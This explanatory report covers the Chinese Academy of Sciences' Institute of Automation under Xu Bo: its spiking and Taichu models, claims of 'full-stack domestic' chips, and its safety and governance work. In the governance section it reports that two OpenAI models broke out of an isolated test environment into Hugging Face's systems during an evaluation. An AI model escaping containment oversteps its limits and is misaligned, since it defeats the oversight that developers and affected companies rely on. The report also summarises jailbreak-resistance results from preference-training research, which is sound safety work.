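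Pan and colleagues also built a version without spikes for current Nvidia chips, because neuromorphic hardware is not yet widely available. That version is probably the most practical part of the project for now. So far, the work Xu supervised gives decent evidence that a team can use little compute to convert a language model into one that handles long texts faster, but only weak evidence that spikes will cut AI's energy use.

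### "Full-stack domestic"

Zidong Taichu 2.0 was trained on American chips, although Xu had presented the platform in 2021 as independent of foreign technology. At the launch, according to Science and Technology Daily, he defined "full-stack domestic" (全栈国产化) as meaning that the underlying computing power, the model and the software framework were all independently developed. He also listed efficient training and deployment on domestic hardware and software among the platform's three key technologies.

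The definition covers who developed the technology, not who manufactured it. For instance, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the Ascend 910 chip that Huawei designed and launched in 2019.

Domestic chips have strategic value for China because a decision in Washington can cut off a laboratory that depends on American ones. The United States began restricting Huawei's access to American technology in 2019, and in 2022 it restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. The 2021 report ends with a prediction that full-stack domestic platforms, described as strategically important for China, will change the rules of AI development and gradually form "barriers" (壁垒), presumably against competitors. The prediction may be the reporter's or the institute's rather than Xu's, because it is unattributed, while the sentence before it names Xu as the speaker. Xu does not appear to have set out the strategic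 argument elsewhere.

The domestic base consisted of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, its MindSpore framework, and CANN, the software layer between them. Developers describe a model in MindSpore, which works out the calculations for training it, much as PyTorch does for most of the world. CANN turns those calculations into commands for the chips. The instructions for *Taichu-GLIDE*, the image model in the Taichu family, require both MindSpore and CANN. MindSpore had passed 13 million downloads by December 2025, as Cui Shuang (崔爽) reported in *昇思MindSpore AI框架下载量超1300万*. This indicates real interest, though one developer can account for many downloads.

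The third part was the Wuhan AI Computing Center, which opened in May 2021, two months before the launch. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that the centre hosts Zidong Taichu and grew from 100 petaflops to 400 by September 2024. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. If the centre counts 16-bit calculations, as is usual, its original capacity matched the peak of about 320 A100s. Huawei's Atlas 950, which Yang saw in Shanghai in July 2026, links 1,024 chips and reaches 1,000 petaflops, though at a less demanding 8-bit precision.

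### Running, training and competing

People use "full-stack domestic" to suggest at least three things: that a model runs on Chinese chips, that its developers trained it from scratch on those chips, and that it competes with the world's best models.

There is good evidence that large models run on Chinese chips. In one test, SpikingBrain ran on MetaX hardware at between 77% and 93% of an A100's speed. To move it to that hardware, the team had to adapt or rewrite parts of the software and use older versions of standard tools.

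It is harder to establish that CASIA's models were trained from scratch on Chinese chips. MindSpore credits Ascend and the Wuhan centre with supporting Zidong Taichu, and the original model may well have been trained there. But *OPT*, the closest published research, used four Nvidia V100s. Hubei Daily journalists Wen Jun, Jiang Shenglai and Li Yifan (文俊, 姜胜来, 李一帆, 2025) described version 4.0 as Chinese "from algorithm to hardware", but gave no details of a training run. SpikingBrain 1.0 was trained on Chinese chips, but Alibaba had already done most of the training. The latest Taichu model includes an Nvidia vision component, so it would not count as trained from scratch, whatever chips the team used.

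Reports about other Chinese models need the same care. In June 2026 Sina carried a Shenzhen government notice that a team including Huawei had completed "full-parameter post-training" of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Ascend 910C chips. The notice rightly distinguishes running an existing model from training one from scratch. The team did a third kind of work, adjusting all the parameters of a model that DeepSeek had already trained.

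That is still a serious achievement. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* says the cluster had at least 1,000 chips, and that training is the work Chinese firms have found hardest to move off Nvidia. A technical report on post-training the DeepSeek-V4 family, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), lists some of the reasons, including severe memory pressure and the time chips spend waiting for data from one another. Training from scratch on Ascend is also possible. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained its 135-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra that way. These reports support claims about Huawei's hardware, but not Xu's description of Zidong Taichu.

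The published results do not show that CASIA's models compete with the best. SpikingBrain scores below the modest Qwen models it came from, and the latest Taichu model's first-place rankings, as reported by Yicai, were all against small models. Hardware may become less of an obstacle. Sugon, a Chinese company, exhibited a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI processors at the same Shanghai conference, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). A cluster that size could in principle train a very large model, but CASIA would still need access to it, as well as the data and engineers to use it.

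## Safety and governance in Xu's statements and the institute's work

Xu's only known argument about governing AI takes up the four-sentence final paragraph of the 2023 article with Poo. Xu and Poo warn that the power to design and use large models could end up with a few corporations "mainly driven by profits" and with individuals whose motives are uncertain. They think this could be as dangerous as the unregulated use of nuclear power or biotechnology. They therefore want all governments and industries to agree on how to guide general AI over the coming decades, and call this a necessary step "for the survival of humanity".

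### The argument of 2023

Few organisations could afford to train a leading model in 2023, so the worry about concentration was reasonable. But the sentence seems to combine two worries with opposite remedies. Publishing models that anyone can run, as the Taichu company does with ZDTaichu5.0-9B, helps if the danger is that a few companies control AI. It also increases the danger from outsiders with bad intentions, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Perhaps Xu and Poo were worried only about bad intentions among the people who own or run the companies, in which case the two worries are nearly the same.

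Profit is a plausible reason for carelessness, since companies racing for customers may skip tests. But a state laboratory or an army can also race a rival, and Xu and Poo don't discuss the concentration of AI in states. The omission is conspicuous given their own comparisons, because governments built the world's nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that bans them. It matters because they want governments to provide much of the remedy. Both worked for a state academy, but there is no evidence that this is why they left the subject out.

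Nuclear power and biotechnology also suggest different kinds of regulation. Inspectors can count nuclear material, which is scarce and hard to make, but dangerous biological work can happen in fairly ordinary laboratories, and the biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate. AI is more like nuclear technology during training, when a developer needs thousands of chips, and this suggests rules on chips and data centres. Once training is finished, people can copy the model file, so AI becomes more like biotechnology and rules on releasing models make more sense. Xu and Poo propose neither kind of rule, name no institution to write or enforce them, and cite no source for the size of the danger.

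A consensus among "all governments and industries" is very hard to reach, because any single government or company could block it. The article appeared on 3 November 2023, the day after a summit at Bletchley Park in England where China, the United States and other countries signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Governments could evidently agree on a general statement, but guiding the technology for decades would take much more. A narrower agreement among the countries that make and own most of the advanced chips might achieve a lot without waiting for everyone else.

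Xu and Poo focus on who controls AI and barely discuss systems that escape control. Their remark that general AI could harm society is broad enough to include such systems, but they go no further. That omission looks more serious since July 2026, when China News Service (2026) reported in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* that OpenAI had admitted GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model got out of control during an internal evaluation. The models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fixing that called for better testing and containment rather than a change in who owned the models. A global agreement could require such measures, but Xu and Poo don't mention them.

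### Xu's other statements, and Zeng Yi's

Xu does not appear to have spoken publicly about regulation, what would make AI trustworthy, or how a laboratory should divide its effort between capability and safety. According to reports by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and MindSpore, the 2023 launch speech was about what the new model could do. Launch speeches usually focus on capabilities, so this is not evidence that Xu thought safety unimportant.

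The views of Zeng Yi, a CASIA professor, don't fill this gap because they are not necessarily Xu's. In *Yi Zeng*, BrainCog Lab lists Zeng as founding director of the institute's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. In March 2023 Zeng signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023) interviewed Zeng about the letter that May for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily. Zeng said that companies were all building large models while few explained how they would prevent harm, and that potential risks could become real within weeks. Zeng doubted that a six-month pause would be enough, but thought it much better than no preparation.

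Five weeks after the interview appeared, Xu presented Zidong Taichu 2.0. This did not contradict the letter, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and there is no evidence that Taichu 2.0 was one. But his colleagues' views can't be taken as his, and there is no sign that Xu himself supported the letter.

The institute's work on safety is easier to describe, though "safety" covers several aims. Some researchers want a model's answers to be accurate and harmless, others want models to comply with the state's content rules, and others want to prevent powerful systems from causing a catastrophe. A model can meet one of these aims and fail the others. For example, one that avoids every banned political topic may still misread an X-ray or help somebody build a weapon. Official statements often don't distinguish between these aims. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building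 through International Cooperation* (2024), a statement on the website of Zeng's centre, gives the goal as "safe, reliable, and controllable" technology, which could mean any of them.

### Reliable and harmless answers

CASIA's Taichu model centre aims to build an "interpretable, trustworthy, and evolvable" platform, according to its website, as translated by Hannas and colleagues. An interpretable system is one that people can understand well enough to see why it gave an answer. The quoted aim includes no test of whether a model meets it, and no source attributes the wording to Xu.

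In *MM-RLHF*, a more substantial piece of work, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained multimodal models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Xu isn't one of the paper's 20 authors, half of whom list CASIA as an affiliation. The project leader, Yi-Fan Zhang, did the work during an internship with the video company Kuaishou, so the paper is more a joint product than an institute programme.

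The team started with 10 million examples and selected about 30,000 varied questions about images and videos, of which 1,999 concerned safety. Leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote competing answers. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and ranking them. An image question with a long answer took over eight minutes on average. The rankings produced more than 120,000 pairs of answers, each with a preferred answer.

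The team first used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that writes a critique of an answer and then gives it a score, r. Its scoring error for each pair is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the gap widens to 3, the loss drops to about 0.05. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in the order that people chose.

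The team then trained the multimodal model itself, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely than they had been at the start. Some pairs are nearly ties, so the strength of each update, β, depends on the gap between the reward model's scores, δ:

β(δ) = β₀ × (1 + w × (1 − e^(−kδ)))

β₀ is the ordinary strength, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.1, w limits the increase, and k controls how fast β grows with the gap. If w and k are both given an invented value of 0.5, a gap of 0.2 gives a strength of about 0.105 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.139. With these values, clear preferences count for more, but never more than 1.5 times the ordinary amount.

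These are some safety results for LLaVA-OV-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. Lower scores are better for attacks, and higher scores are better for identifying risks.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks seeking explicit content, using text | 60.4% | 10.6% |
| Attacks seeking explicit content, using images | 80.1% | 24.2% |
| Attacks combining text and images | 41.2% | 8.3% |
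| Images altered to force a chosen answer | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| Identifying risks | 82.0% | 76.0% |

The model also improved at conversation, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. The team overstated the effect, though, when it said that training cut unsafe behaviour by at least 50%. The average rate fell from 40.2% to 13.9% for the 7B model, but by less than a third for the two smaller models. Zhang and colleagues did not test Zidong Taichu, so their results don't show how safe it is.

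### State content rules and Party values

Preference training works the same way whoever supplies the preferences. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required public generative AI services to uphold the twelve "core socialist values", which include prosperity, patriotism, the rule of law and friendliness. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, developers whose models pass registration probably censor them with both alignment training and keyword filters. Regulators cleared Zidong Taichu for public use at the end of August 2023, in the first group of models they approved, so its public version presumably uses similar methods.

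Hannas and colleagues make a stronger claim in their study of Wuhan, describing AI there as "imbued with the Chinese Communist Party's pre-defined values" and naming CASIA among the organisations behind the project. They say developers build in values that drive the AI to explore its surroundings and that keep what it learns and produces in line with the Party's needs.

Hannas and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from Zhu Songchun's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Their endnotes cite their own earlier report and a paper on Zhu's system, where "values" are digital guidelines that motivate an AI to seek information and act on it. The standards behind these values include "social value" and "group value". The values sound more like an artificial drive than a political doctrine, though a developer could use them to install one. In the earlier report, they also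 say that the Chinese government sponsors research on putting values into AI, but that claim is about national policy.

Hannas and colleagues distinguish CASIA's large model in Wuhan, built to serve industry and research, from the simulated society that Zhu's side is building there as a tool of social governance. They offer no evidence that anyone put Zhu's value system into Zidong Taichu, so their claim can't simply be applied to CASIA, still less to Xu.

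Better evidence about CASIA appeared a month after the Wuhan report and partly supports it. In *CVC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 250,000 rules of conduct around the twelve core socialist values, which they divided into 50 narrower ones. Much of the team belonged to Zeng's laboratory at CASIA, and Xu was not an author. The sources included People's Daily and Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's study app. The team also drew on two large English-language collections of moral rules, but kept only 11% of one and 34% of the other after removing duplicates and rules that were incomplete, irrelevant or at odds with its framework.

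Wu and colleagues argue that existing tests treat Western views on subjects such as abortion and firearms as universal. That is a fair complaint, and many of the rules they kept concern ordinary honesty and kindness. It is less certain that they captured Chinese values. In tests on six sensitive themes, Chinese annotators favoured answers based on the rules 87.5% of the time, but there were only five annotators. The team also gave 17 language models 10,998 moral dilemmas, and the models disagreed on 7,191 of them.

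Researchers at CASIA used the rules in these experiments to write tests and compare models. They were measuring how well AI fits values that the state defines, and alignment was a stated purpose. This does not show that the separate Taichu team trained its model on those values.

### Preventing catastrophic harm

CASIA also leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which officials unveiled at a technology forum in March 2025. Superalignment means keeping an AI system aligned even when it is much more capable than the people supervising it. Preference training becomes unreliable at that point because annotators can't sensibly rank answers they can't judge.

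Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile* describes a plan to combine external supervision with mechanisms inside the AI system. Peking University and Beijing Normal University are partners in the laboratory. Zeng is the founding director, according to SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI. Liu Chao, a psychology professor, is the deputy director, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Neither of the Beijing Normal University pages mentions Xu, who may no longer have been CASIA's director by then.

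*Redefining Superalignment* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of superalignment from weaker supervisors controlling stronger systems to people and AI adapting to each other in a shared society. Xu is not one of its 16 authors. At a Beijing forum in July 2026, Zeng said that, in addition to outside governance, models need the capacity to perceive themselves, take another's perspective and feel empathy, so that they form their own moral judgements. But a system good at understanding people could also be good at manipulating them, and supervisors would still need a way to tell moral judgement from a convincing imitation.

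Zeng also told the forum that the team had listed 176 kinds of harmful human behaviour and had so far seen fewer than 30 of them in large models. Zeng concluded that many risks had yet to appear. That may be right, but the models might also lack some of those behaviours, or the tests might not trigger them.

China News Service listed Zeng at that forum as holding a chair at Renmin University, so it is unclear whether Zeng still runs the CASIA bodies. In October 2025 Zeng was still directing the ethics centre, according to ANSO (2025), an international alliance of science organisations. At an ANSO meeting that month, Zeng helped launch a research network on AI development and governance, open especially to poorer countries. The network is probably the nearest thing at CASIA to the international effort that Xu and Poo called for, though its members are researchers, who can advise governments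 and companies but can't make commitments for them.

The key laboratory has over 50 researchers across its three institutions. According to Hannas and colleagues, Wuhan AI Research, CASIA's engineering partner on Zidong Taichu, planned for a team of 200. These figures are hard to compare because the first is a reported total shared with two universities and the second is a recruitment target. Determining how CASIA divided its effort between capability and safety would require comparable budgets or staff counts, which are not available.
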